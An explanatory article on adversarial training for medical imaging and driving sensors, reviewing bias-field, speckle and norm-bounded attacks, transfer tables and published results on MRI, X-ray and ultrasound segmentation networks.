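# Adversarial training against imaging artefacts and sensor noise: what it protects against and how far the protection extends

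## Adversarial training and how its reach is measured

Adversarial training is a method of making a neural network harder to mislead. It alters each example in the dataset in the way that most increases the current network's error, within limits the engineer sets beforehand, and then trains the network on the altered version instead of the original. The method comes from image recognition, where researchers found around 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier give wrong answers with high confidence.

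Adversarial training is particularly useful in medical imaging and automated driving because both depend on sensors whose faults are fairly well known to their users. An MRI scanner can brighten one side of the picture, ultrasound images carry a grain called speckle, camera images blur as the car moves, and a LiDAR unit (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) can record points where there is no object. Engineers can search for the most damaging version of such a disturbance and train the network on it. It is much harder to establish whether a network that withstands one disturbance also withstands others.

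### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition. Given an image x that a classifier labels correctly, a measure d of the distance between images, and a budget ε, an adversarial example is any valid image z with d(x, z) ≤ ε that the classifier labels differently. The perturbation set contains every alteration the budget allows.

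Most machine-learning papers measure distance with a norm. A limit on the L∞ norm caps the change to each pixel, so an attacker may change every pixel independently within that cap. A common limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. A limit on the L2 norm caps the square root of the summed squared changes, which lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in a few pixels. Attacks under either limit are called norm-bounded attacks.

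But the set doesn't have to be defined by a norm. It could contain every smooth brightness field up to a given strength, or every motion blur up to a given length. Perturbations like these, which copy how a particular scanner or camera fails, are domain-specific. The choice of set matters because adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness to alterations outside it.

### Training as a min-max problem

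Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem in the form that has since become standard:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image drawn from the data D, y for its correct label, δ for an alteration from the perturbation set S, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attack searches for the δ that maximises the loss, and training adjusts θ to minimise the resulting loss. Surveys in both applied fields use the same formula: Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, and Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*.

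In practice the training loop runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. For each image, pick a random starting point inside the perturbation set.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, move the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pull it back into the set if it has left. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
4. Update the weights so as to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
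5. Draw the next batch and attack again, now against the updated weights.

Because of step 5, the attack adapts as the network changes, unlike a fixed stock of difficult images added to the training data. For step 4, a classical theorem by Danskin guarantees that, under smoothness conditions, the gradient at the worst-case input points the right way for the whole min-max problem. Real networks break those conditions, and the search in step 3 only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

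*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack for step 3 that needs the least computation. It takes one full-size step, adding ε to each pixel where the gradient is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the many-step version described in the loop, where the projection in step 3 keeps the image inside the set. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps to train on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They also found that FGSM can be too weak to train on. At large ε, networks trained with FGSM overfitted to the narrow range of images it produces and had no resistance to PGD.

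TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, changes the objective:

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(X),Y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X'} L(f(X), f(X'))\right]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on the clean image X. The second penalises any difference between the network's output on X and its output on the most disruptive altered version X′, regardless of the correct label Y. The engineer sets the weight 1/λ to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for stability. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

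In medical papers, "adversarial training" can also mean something unrelated. In *Adversarial training and dilated convolutions for brain MRI segmentation*, Moeskops, Veta and colleagues (2017) trained a network to outline brain tissue alongside a second network, called a discriminator, that learned to tell manual outlines from automatic ones. They did this to get cleaner outlines on ordinary scans. The procedure doesn't involve attacking the input, so it provides no evidence about the kind of robustness discussed here.

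### Why copy the sensor?

One reason for a hospital not to reuse the L∞ set from the machine-learning literature is that its perturbations are unrealistic for medical imaging. MRI, CT, X-ray and ultrasound images differ in their intensity distributions and channels, and Dong and colleagues argue that attacks and defences built for photographs are difficult to carry over directly. The L∞ set also includes patterns that raise one pixel and lower its neighbour across thousands of pixels, which poorly model a scanner whose coil picks up signal unevenly.

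Step 4 of the loop reuses the original label, which is valid only if the alteration doesn't change the correct answer. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier study that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. No classifier could really achieve that, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. In medical images, much smaller changes can make the label wrong, since the region that decides the diagnosis often covers only a few pixels. Unrestricted pixel changes could erase a small lesion, and the network would then learn to report a lesion that the image no longer contains. A smooth brightness field leaves the lesion in place, but limiting alterations to those that imitate the sensor doesn't fully prevent the problem, because a strong enough blur also removes a small lesion.

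Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on normal inputs. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 for a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, an easier task, clean accuracy hardly changed. They also constructed an extreme example of the conflict, in which two classes alternate in stripes of width ε along a line. The perfect classifier makes no mistakes on clean points, but an attacker with budget ε can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, which raises the classifier's error to 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% with or without the attacker, so it counts as more robust.

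The problem in the toy case is that the perturbation set is too wide for the task, so the perturbation also changes the true class. A set limited to changes the sensor can produce should be easier for the network, which only has to keep its answer steady under those changes. This is a reasonable expectation, not a theorem. A sensor-based set is also not usually contained in the standard one. A brightness field may change thousands of pixels by far more than 8/255, so training on small, independent pixel changes does not guarantee protection against it, or vice versa.

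### Accident and attack

The same mathematics applies to both accidents and attacks. In an accident, such as when a scanner drifts or the road is dark, nobody chose the conditions to make the model fail, and the hospital or carmaker wants to know how often it fails across the conditions it will meet. In an attack, somebody deliberately picks the worst case. Dong and colleagues mention insurance fraud as a motive for attacking a diagnosis system, though they concede that it can be difficult to imagine how anyone would carry out such attacks. Yan and Yin give the example of a maliciously modified traffic sign.

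In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) measured the gap between the two on brain MRI using the Dice score, which rates the overlap between a predicted and a reference outline from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). A DenseNet network without adversarial training scored 0.861 on clean scans and 0.848 on scans with Rician noise, which they chose as typical of MRI. Its average fell to 0.667 on adversarial images that were as similar to the originals as the noisy scans were, by a standard measure. The noise result therefore greatly understates the harm an attacker could do, but the adversarial result may overstate the risk when there is no attacker because, as Paschali and colleagues note, such examples may not occur in naturally acquired data.

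Training on a worst-case bias field falls between the two. A scanner could produce such a disturbance, but the search selects a much more damaging instance than chance usually would. The training is a conservative stress test for accidental disturbances, and it helps against attacks only if the attacker is confined to bias fields.

### A worked example

A linear classifier shows why protection against one kind of change can mean so little for another. The argument follows Goodfellow and colleagues.

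Suppose a classifier takes images of 10,000 pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and reports a lesion if the score is positive. Half of the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01. If an image has a score of 1, its pixels with positive weights are on average only 0.02 brighter than those with negative weights, since 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 1.

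An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.02, about five grey levels, lowers the score most by darkening every pixel with a positive weight and brightening every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so 10,000 pixels lower it by 2, to −1, and the model no longer reports the lesion.

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 changes the pixels by a similar amount, but at random, so most of their contributions to the score cancel. The standard deviation of the score is 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02, and flipping the decision would take a deviation fifty times as large. A uniform brightness gain of 2% multiplies every pixel, and therefore the score, by 1.02. This moves the score 0.02 further from the threshold, and no positive gain can flip its sign.

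The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), gives an idea of what each disturbance would contribute to training:

| Change to the image | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.313 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.02 | 1 ± 0.02 | 0.313 on average |
| Brightness gain of 2% | 1.02 | 0.308 |
| Worst case, 0.02 per pixel | −1 | 1.313 |

Training on the noise or the brightness gain is almost the same as training on clean images, because the loss hardly differs. Training on the worst case subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the score, here 0.02 × 100 = 2, which raises the loss enough to push training towards different weights. Perfect accuracy under noise and brightness changes is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in the worst case.

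The result depends on the signs of the weights. If they had all been positive, with a suitable constant subtracted to set the threshold, the worst case would have been simply to darken the image, and training on darker images would have helped a lot. Transfer depends on how much the training disturbance overlaps with the directions in which the model is sensitive. In a deep network, nobody can identify those directions just by looking at the weights.

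Goodfellow and colleagues ran essentially this comparison on real networks that classify handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. An undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% for one type of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on FGSM images reduced the error to 17.9%.

Their broader claim is that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts the assumption behind this claim, reporting that networks are markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. Many small input changes can still add up to a large change in a linear model's output, but a deep network can also be fragile for other reasons.

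### The transfer table and four distances

A transfer table is the natural way to record how far protection extends. Each row shows what a model was trained on, each column shows what it was tested on, and each cell gives the accuracy, Dice score or other measure for that pairing. The first row is for an undefended model and the first column is for clean inputs. "Transfer" here refers to the protection, although the literature also uses the word for attack images that fool a model other than the one they were made for.

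A test can lie at various distances from training. Take a model trained with PGD under an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Distance | What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another algorithm in the same set | Only the method of search | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
| A larger size | The budget | PGD at 16/255 |
| Another type of perturbation | The kind of alteration allowed | A worst-case brightness field |
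| A random corruption | Nobody searches for the worst case | Ordinary camera noise |

Testing a defence with **another attack algorithm** seems like the easiest test, and many published defences have failed it. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to run this test. It combines four attacks with fixed settings: two improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; FAB, which searches for the smallest change that flips the decision; and Square Attack, which uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein retested 49 published models and found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, with a gap of more than ten percentage points in 13 cases.

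One cause is that when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. One model in the set kept 89.5% accuracy against the AutoAttack component that uses this loss and 0% against the component with a rescaled one. The model had seemed robust only because the first search stalled. AutoAttack later became a common test of robustness, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, with AutoAttack scores for more than 120 defences. However, AutoAttack's four attacks were made for norm-bounded sets, so anyone who tests a bias field or a LiDAR object has to supply the search, and readers have to judge how thorough it was.

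Testing with perturbations larger than the training budget shows whether protection fades gradually or collapses. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at ε = 0.3, lost accuracy sharply just above that value.

For sensors, the most important comparison is with **another type of perturbation**. The same MNIST network kept much of its accuracy under L2 attacks, but Mądry and colleagues tested this only with PGD, so the result has the weakness just described.

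Random corruption is usually a milder test than an adversarial attack, but it can fall outside the alterations that training covers. Min-max training already covers noise that stays within 8/255 of the original image, so a good score on such noise doesn't show additional robustness. The training doesn't cover heavy camera noise or fog, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to either.

These distances can't be ranked on a single scale. A new test may change both the type and the size of the perturbation, and either change could then explain a poor result.

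### Static and adaptive tests

Some studies use a static test, in which they compute a batch of attack images once, usually on the undefended model, and show the same images to every model. An adaptive attack instead computes new images against the defended model, using knowledge of the defence.

How robust a network appears can depend heavily on which model is used to compute the attack images. Mądry and colleagues attacked their hardened CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, with seven-step PGD. Its accuracy was 86.0% on images computed on an undefended copy, 64.2% on images from a separately trained hardened copy, and 50.0% on images computed on the network itself. Using twenty steps lowered the last figure to 45.8%.

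The linear classifier shows why. Suppose retraining changes the signs of 40% of its weights but not their sizes, and the new classifier also gives the image a score of 1. The old attack now changes 6,000 pixels in the direction that lowers the score and 4,000 in the direction that raises it, so the score falls by only 0.4 and stays positive at 0.6. A fresh attack on the new weights still lowers the score by 2. The static test would therefore record a successful defence even though the classifier is no safer than before.

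Static images are sometimes the stronger test. In the experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial images made against the undefended network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from FGSM applied to it directly. Attacking a network directly should be at least as effective as reusing images made against another, so the single FGSM step was probably missing the worst case. A sensible evaluation runs both tests and keeps the lower accuracy. Croce and Hein consider even AutoAttack, with its fixed settings, a minimal test for a new defence.

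### The undefended baseline

Every column also needs a figure for an undefended model. A hardened network that scores 85% on blurred road images has gained a lot if the undefended one scores 40%, but nothing if it also scores 85%. The DenseNet of Paschali and colleagues lost only 0.013 of its Dice score to Rician noise without any defence, so there was almost nothing for any training method to recover. A baseline also reveals harm, since training against one disturbance can leave a model worse than an undefended one against another.

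The baseline should have the same architecture and training data as the adversarially trained model. Paschali and colleagues compared three undefended segmentation networks whose clean scores were within 0.02 of each other. Under the same noise, the networks scored 0.595, 0.759 and 0.848. Researchers who adversarially trained the third network and used the first as the baseline could credit the training with a gain of about 0.25 that came from the choice of network.

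## Scanner artefacts as adversarial examples: bias fields in MRI and speckle in ultrasound

A bias field is a smooth change in brightness across an MRI scan. Unevenness in the scanner's magnetic field causes it, and it can make the same tissue look bright on one side of the picture and dark on the other. Correction software exists, but the artefact is hard to remove completely. The usual model multiplies the image by the field:

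$$I_{\text{bias}}(x,y) = I(x,y)\,\Phi(x,y)$$

I(x, y) is the brightness at a point and Φ(x, y) is the bias field there. Φ stays fairly close to 1 and changes slowly from pixel to pixel. A corner where Φ is 1.2 appears 20% too bright.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, used this model to adversarially train networks for segmentation, the task of outlining an organ in a scan. The attack searched for the bias field that changed the network's outline the most. They call the bias field a physical attack on the network, but their goal was to train a network with labelled scans from one or three patients, not to make it secure. Labelled scans are scarce because outlining them by hand is slow and needs an expert.

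### How the search works

For each training scan, the program goes through the following steps:

1. Lay a 4 × 4 grid of control points over the image and give each point a random value.
2. Interpolate between the points with a third-order B-spline, a smooth surface made of cubic pieces, to get a value for every pixel. These values are logarithms, so taking the exponential gives a field that is always positive.
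3. Multiply the scan by the field, run the network on both the original and the altered scan, and measure how much the two predicted outlines differ.
4. Compute the gradient of that difference with respect to the control points, and move the points one step in the direction that increases it.
5. Rebuild the field and rescale it so that no pixel becomes more than 30% brighter or darker.
6. Update the network's weights to reduce both the ordinary segmentation error on the original scan and the difference between the two outlines.

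This is single-step PGD, except that the gradient step changes 16 numbers instead of the 16,384 pixels of a 128 × 128 image. Smoothness rules out most of the patterns in an L∞ set, but a pixel of brightness 0.5 can still end up anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65, a shift of up to 38 grey levels instead of the usual 8.

The training loss for a labelled scan is

$$L = L_{\text{seg}}(p, y) + \lambda\left[D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \hat{p}) + 0.5\, D_{\text{contour}}(p, \hat{p})\right]$$

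where p is the network's prediction on the original scan, p̂ its prediction on the altered one, and y the expert's outline. The Kullback-Leibler term D_KL compares the probabilities that the network assigns at each pixel. The contour term runs an edge filter over both predictions and compares the edges, so that it penalises boundaries that have moved.

As in TRADES, the bracketed part doesn't contain the correct label. The program can therefore search for harmful bias fields on scans that nobody has outlined, and Chen and colleagues added such scans to the training with a smaller weight (λ = 0.1 instead of 1). But the bracketed part measures only consistency. If the network outlines the same wrong region on the original and altered scans, this part doesn't penalise the error, and only the first term can correct it.

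### Learning from one or three hearts

The scans came from the Automated Cardiac Diagnosis Challenge (ACDC), a public set of heart MRI from 100 people. The task was to outline the muscle wall of the left ventricle. Chen and colleagues trained a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on labelled scans from one or three people and tested it on scans from 20 others. They repeated each run five times with labelled scans from different people. Every method except the first in the table used ordinary random augmentation, such as rotations, flips, elastic deformations and changes in overall brightness and contrast.

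| Training | Dice, 1 labelled person | Dice, 3 labelled people |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.293 | 0.544 |
| Random augmentation | 0.560 | 0.796 |
| + Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 0.575 | 0.801 |
| + worst-case pixel noise | 0.570 | 0.811 |
| + worst-case bias field | 0.650 | 0.826 |
| + worst-case pixel noise, 25 unlabelled people | 0.625 | 0.826 |
| + worst-case bias field, 25 unlabelled people | 0.692 | 0.830 |

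The paper's text gives 0.686 instead of 0.692 for the last method with one label, a discrepancy too small to change the ranking. An earlier system that trained generative networks on the unlabelled scans had reached 0.710 with one label and 0.823 with three, so the much simpler bias-field method roughly matched it.

A second experiment trained on 14 people, all healthy, and tested mostly on patients with one of four heart conditions. The average Dice score rose from 0.841 with random augmentation to 0.868 with the worst-case bias field. It barely changed on healthy hearts (0.911 to 0.912) but rose from 0.805 to 0.847 on patients who had had a heart attack.

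Random bias fields with the same consistency loss scored 0.852. So about 0.011 of the total 0.027 gain came from adding bias fields and the consistency loss, and 0.016 came from searching for the worst field instead of using a random one.

The method worked by its own standard, and its gain over random augmentation was larger with one labelled person (0.090) than with three (0.030). The results are much weaker as evidence about robustness. Before the experiments, Chen and colleagues ran bias-correction software on all the scans, including the test scans. The test scans therefore contained little of the disturbance the network was trained to resist, so resistance to bias fields is unlikely to explain the higher scores. They suggest that varied brightness pushes the network to rely on the shape of the heart instead of its texture, which is plausible, but they didn't test this separately. They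 also report no scores for the hardened network under FGSM or PGD, or on scans with motion or added noise.

### Chaining intensity and geometric changes

In an extension submitted in 2021, the same group let the search combine four kinds of change: pixel noise, a bias field, a movement of the whole image (shifting, rotating or rescaling), and a smooth local deformation of the anatomy. The program includes each with probability one half, applies the chosen ones in random order, and passes the gradient back through the chain to adjust all their settings together.

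Rotating the heart also rotates the correct outline, so comparing the two predictions directly would penalise a network for a correct prediction. For geometric changes, the program therefore applies the inverse transformation to the second prediction before comparing it with the first. A person still has to set the limits, and the group chose the limit for deformations by looking at the resulting images.

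With labelled scans from three people and unlabelled scans from 25, the average Dice score over three heart structures was 0.780 for random chains of transformations and 0.808 for adversarial ones. For bias fields alone, searching for the worst case raised the score from 0.786 to 0.796. On prostate MRI, with labelled scans from three people and unlabelled scans from 11, the search raised the score from 0.627 to 0.649 for the chain but only from 0.609 to 0.612 for the bias field. Most of the extra benefit therefore seems to have come from the other transformations, especially the local deformations, which alone scored 0.801 on hearts, almost as high as the full chain.

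All of these scores again come from ordinary scans in the same two datasets. A chain widens the perturbation set, which ought to cover more of what occurs in hospitals, but the experiments didn't include any artefact or attack from outside that set.

### Testing on other artefacts

The most useful evidence on transfer comes from the group's later paper, *Cooperative Training and Latent Space Data Augmentation for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (Chen, Hammernik and colleagues, 2021), where bias-field training was only a baseline for comparison with a new method. The group trained networks on scans of 10 people from ACDC and tested them on scans with four simulated artefacts: bias fields, ghosting (faint shifted copies of the anatomy), motion, and spikes. A spike is a wrong value in k-space, the raw frequency data that an MRI scanner records, and it puts stripes across the whole image.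 The group also tested the networks on 150 people scanned at other sites.

| Trained with | Clean | Other sites | Bias field | Ghosting | Motion | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.768 | 0.391 | 0.489 | 0.696 | 0.749 | 0.490 |
| Worst-case pixel noise | 0.768 | 0.387 | 0.490 | 0.683 | 0.754 | 0.624 |
| Worst-case bias field | 0.757 | 0.601 | 0.671 | 0.677 | 0.735 | 0.384 |

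Training on worst-case bias fields helped a great deal against random bias fields. It helped even more on scans from other sites, perhaps because scanners differ from one another in a smooth way, much as bias fields do. But it did not help with ghosting or motion, and it lowered the Dice score on scans with spikes by 0.106, which Chen and colleagues call a side effect. Scores on clean scans and on those with ghosting or motion also fell by 0.01 to 0.02, but these drops are small for averages over three training runs, and I would not read much into them.

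By contrast, training on worst-case pixel noise raised the score on spikes by 0.134 and left the score on bias fields unchanged. A likely but untested reason is that the stripes that spikes produce alternate between light and dark over short distances, as pixel noise does, while a bias field with 16 control points cannot. A network trained on smooth fields may also learn to rely more on fine edges, which stripes disrupt, though this is also untested.

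The simulated artefacts were random, so the table doesn't show how the networks would perform under worst-case ghosting or bias fields. It also has no row for training on random bias fields, so it doesn't show how much of the gain on other sites depended on the adversarial search.

In *MaxStyle*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison with a different network, training on either 10 or 70 subjects. The artefact column averages over four types, and the last column uses an MRI sequence that gives the heart a very different contrast.

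| Training | Subjects | Mixed artefacts | Other sites | Other sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 0.679 | 0.674 | 0.424 |
| Worst-case bias field | 10 | 0.694 | 0.752 | 0.533 |
| MaxStyle | 10 | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.687 |
| Baseline | 70 | 0.779 | 0.810 | 0.597 |
| Worst-case bias field | 70 | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.626 |
| MaxStyle | 70 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.767 |

Most of the advantage of bias-field training disappears with 70 subjects. This fits the 2020 results, where the gain already shrank when the number of labels rose from one to three. So a hospital with plenty of labelled scans has less reason to use the method.

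The column of mixed artefacts deserves some suspicion, because an average over artefacts can rise slightly even when the network gets much worse on one of them. In the 2021 table, the average of the four artefact columns is 0.606 for standard training and 0.617 for bias-field training, a small gain much like the one here. That average combines a gain of 0.182 on bias fields with a loss of 0.106 on spikes.

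MaxStyle is also adversarial training, but with a broader set of perturbations. A second branch of the network reconstructs the scan from the network's internal features. The adversarial search changes the mean and spread of those features to find the image style that most damages the segmentation, while leaving the anatomy nearly intact. MaxStyle did better than bias-field training in every column except clean scans, where it scored slightly lower (0.873 against 0.887 with 70 subjects). This suggests that bias-field training transferred poorly partly because its perturbation set was narrow, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

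### Which artefacts matter now

Bias fields did a lot of damage to the undefended heart network of 2021, but they aren't the worst artefact for every model. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) tested random artefacts on brain scans and found that ghosting did the most harm to a tumour segmentation model. The Dice overlap between the model's outlines on clean and corrupted scans fell from 0.79 at the mildest level of ghosting to 0.69 at the strongest. Rician noise came second and k-space spikes third, while bias fields had comparatively little effect. These scores measure consistency with the model's own output on clean scans, not accuracy. Still, a hospital with a model like this would gain little from bias-field training, since in the heart experiment that training didn't help with ghosting and made the network do worse on spikes.

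Some recent work searches for adversarial perturbations in the way the scanner collects its data instead of in the finished image. An MRI scanner measures k-space along a planned trajectory, and small errors in the trajectory distort the image. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) describes networks that reconstruct images from k-space data and are trained on the worst trajectory errors. For radial trajectories, an FGSM step shifts the sampling points by at most ε in the direction that most increases the reconstruction error. For Cartesian sampling, which measures k-space line by line, the attack flips eight entries of the mask that records which lines the scanner measured.

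The hope is that a network trained against the worst trajectory will also cope with milder, accidental errors and with data from other settings. Chen and colleagues used bias fields with the same hope. The perturbations aren't meant to reproduce any specific scanner fault exactly, so how well they represent real faults has to be tested. Other groups have worked with k-space noise and rotations in MRI reconstruction.

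### Smooth brightness changes as attacks

Two papers from 2020 used smooth brightness changes to cause errors in diagnosis networks. In *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-Based X-Ray Recognition*, Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020) attacked three networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and were about 88 to 89% accurate on unaltered images.

Tian and colleagues built the bias field from a polynomial in the image coordinates, of degree up to 10, and warped it with a 16 × 16 grid of control points. They did this because running an ordinary noise attack on the logarithm of the image, where multiplication by the field becomes addition, produces a field that looks like noise rather than a bias field. Their attack takes ten gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss, with penalties for large polynomial coefficients and strong warping. These penalties favour smooth fields but don't set a fixed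 limit on the field's strength, whereas the MRI method limits it to 30%.

Smoothness made the attack much weaker. It succeeded on 34 to 39% of images, whereas most of the pixel-noise attacks in the comparison succeeded on all or nearly all. But its images more often fooled networks they weren't made for, succeeding 6 to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for the noise attacks. That matters when an attacker has no access to the hospital's own model.

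They also tried leaving out the polynomial's lowest-degree terms, which cut the attack's success rate on one network, ResNet50, from 38% to 19%. Much of the damage may therefore come from the broadest variations in brightness, which a coarse grid of control points can also produce. This evidence is only suggestive, because removing terms also gives the attacker fewer parameters to tune.

In *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery*, Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) attacked networks that grade retinal photographs for damage caused by diabetes. Uneven exposure is a common fault in these photographs because the light has to enter and leave through the pupil. Their attack makes brighter and darker copies of the photograph, splits each copy into layers of coarse and fine detail, and blends the copies layer by layer. A gradient search then adjusts the blending weights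 at each position until the network gives the wrong grade. A stronger version replaces each weight with a small filter that also mixes in neighbouring pixels.

Both versions fooled the network they were made for in at least 98% of cases. The plain version kept the image very close to the original, with a structural similarity (SSIM, where 1 means identical) of at least 0.97, but fooled other networks in only 8 to 11% of cases. The filter version fooled other networks in 25 to 85% of cases, but its best SSIM was only about 0.7 and it tended to overexpose the image. Because the filter mixes neighbouring pixels, it can also blur or sharpen the image, which a change in exposure alone cannot do.

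The attack success rate was 34 to 39% on X-rays and nearly 100% on retinal photographs, probably because the retinal attack had more freedom. The X-ray attack adjusts a few dozen polynomial coefficients, while the retinal attack can set a separate weight at every position in every layer. The tasks and networks also differ, so the papers don't prove this explanation. If it is right, a high success rate for a "realistic" attack can partly reflect how wide a range of changes its designers counted as realistic.

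Neither group trained a defence, and Chen and colleagues did not test their adversarially trained networks against attacks like these. Their 4 × 4 grid can produce fewer field shapes than a warped polynomial of degree 10, and far fewer than the retinal attack, so their training might protect against the broadest fields but not the more intricate ones.

### Speckle and phase attacks on ultrasound

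Speckle in ultrasound images comes from interference between reflected sound waves. It multiplies the signal, as a bias field does, but varies over very short distances. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) developed two attacks, one based on speckle and the other on the frequency content of the image. They tried both on a U-Net that outlines thyroid nodules. They had trained the network on clips of 140 nodules and tested it on clips of 31 others.

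The attacker in the study can't see the network's weights or gradients. It can only submit images and see the predicted outlines, up to 500 times per clip, in 50 rounds of 10 candidates. It searches for the candidate whose predicted outline overlaps least with the radiologist's. A real attacker would need to have or estimate the radiologist's outline.

The speckle attack concentrates on the border of the nodule:

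1. Take the network's current outline and compute each pixel's distance from its edge.
2. Give the greatest weight to pixels at a chosen distance from the edge, with the weight fading smoothly on either side.
3. Draw noise from a Rayleigh distribution, which resembles real speckle, and smooth it slightly.
4. Multiply the image by one plus the weighted noise, at a strength between 0.03 and 0.20.

The phase attack works on the image's Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). The attack randomly shifts the phases in a middle band of frequencies, which contains much of the tissue texture, and converts the result back into an image. This moves the texture around instead of just adding grain.

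The speckle attack lowered the mean Dice score from 0.76 to 0.47, with losses on individual clips ranging from 0.04 to 0.78. The phase attack lowered the mean score to 0.65, mostly because the network missed parts of the nodule.

A single norm is a poor guide to realism, as these two attacks show. The speckle attack changed its most altered pixel by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 69 grey levels, but the images still looked much like the originals (SSIM 0.94). The phase attack changed no pixel by more than 0.09 and had a smaller L2 norm, yet its images were less similar to the originals (SSIM 0.82). An L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, would exclude both attacks.

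One missing comparison is with speckle of the same strength and placement, generated without the search. Without it, the damage from choosing the worst candidate can't be separated from the damage that any speckle at the border would cause.

### Cleaning the image instead of retraining

Dietrich and McShannon tested three defences that clean or vary the network's input and leave the network itself unchanged, so none of them is adversarial training. The simplest blurs the image slightly and then applies a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Another makes five randomly resized and blurred copies of the image and averages the network's predictions for them. The most elaborate also shifts the copies, adds noise and changes their brightness, and it gives more weight to predictions that agree with the majority.

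| Defence | Dice under speckle attack | Share of loss recovered | Dice under phase attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | – | 0.65 |
| Blur and median filter | 0.57 | 36% | 0.67 |
| Averaging over random copies | 0.55 | 29% | 0.67 |
| Weighted vote over random copies | 0.55 | 28% | 0.66 |

Each defence lowered the Dice score on clean images by at most about 0.003. All three gains against speckle were statistically significant, but none of the gains against the phase attack was. This makes sense, since blurring should remove grain more easily than it puts displaced texture back. The phase result is not conclusive, however, because there were only 31 test images. The 95% interval for the gain from averaging over random copies runs from −0.03 to +0.07, which is compatible with recovering half of the 0.11 loss.

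Under the phase attack, the blur also appeared to restore 88% of the lost recall, the share of nodule tissue that the network finds. Most of this apparent recovery arises because the blur makes the network draw larger outlines, whether or not the image has been attacked. On clean images, the same blur raised recall from 0.76 to 0.81 and lowered precision from 0.81 to 0.76, since larger outlines include more of the nodule but also more of the healthy tissue around it.

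The test was also static, with attack images made only against the undefended network. Dietrich and McShannon argue that this is realistic because a hospital may add a defence without the attacker's knowledge. However, an attacker who queries the deployed system gets answers produced after the cleaning step, so the search would adapt to the defence even if the attacker didn't know about it. Dietrich and McShannon acknowledge that adaptive attacks or larger query budgets could overcome the defences, so the recovery of 28 to 36% is best read as an upper estimate.

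They propose training on speckle-like and frequency-domain perturbations in future work. Researchers have already trained retinal classifiers on speckle noise and tried to design ultrasound networks that are less sensitive to it. *FSS-Net* (2026) describes a network that outlines the carotid artery by processing spatial and frequency information together. Trained on images without added noise, the network kept a stable score as speckle in the test images increased, though this speckle was random and not aimed at the artery's border.

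## Small lesions lost in accelerated MRI reconstruction

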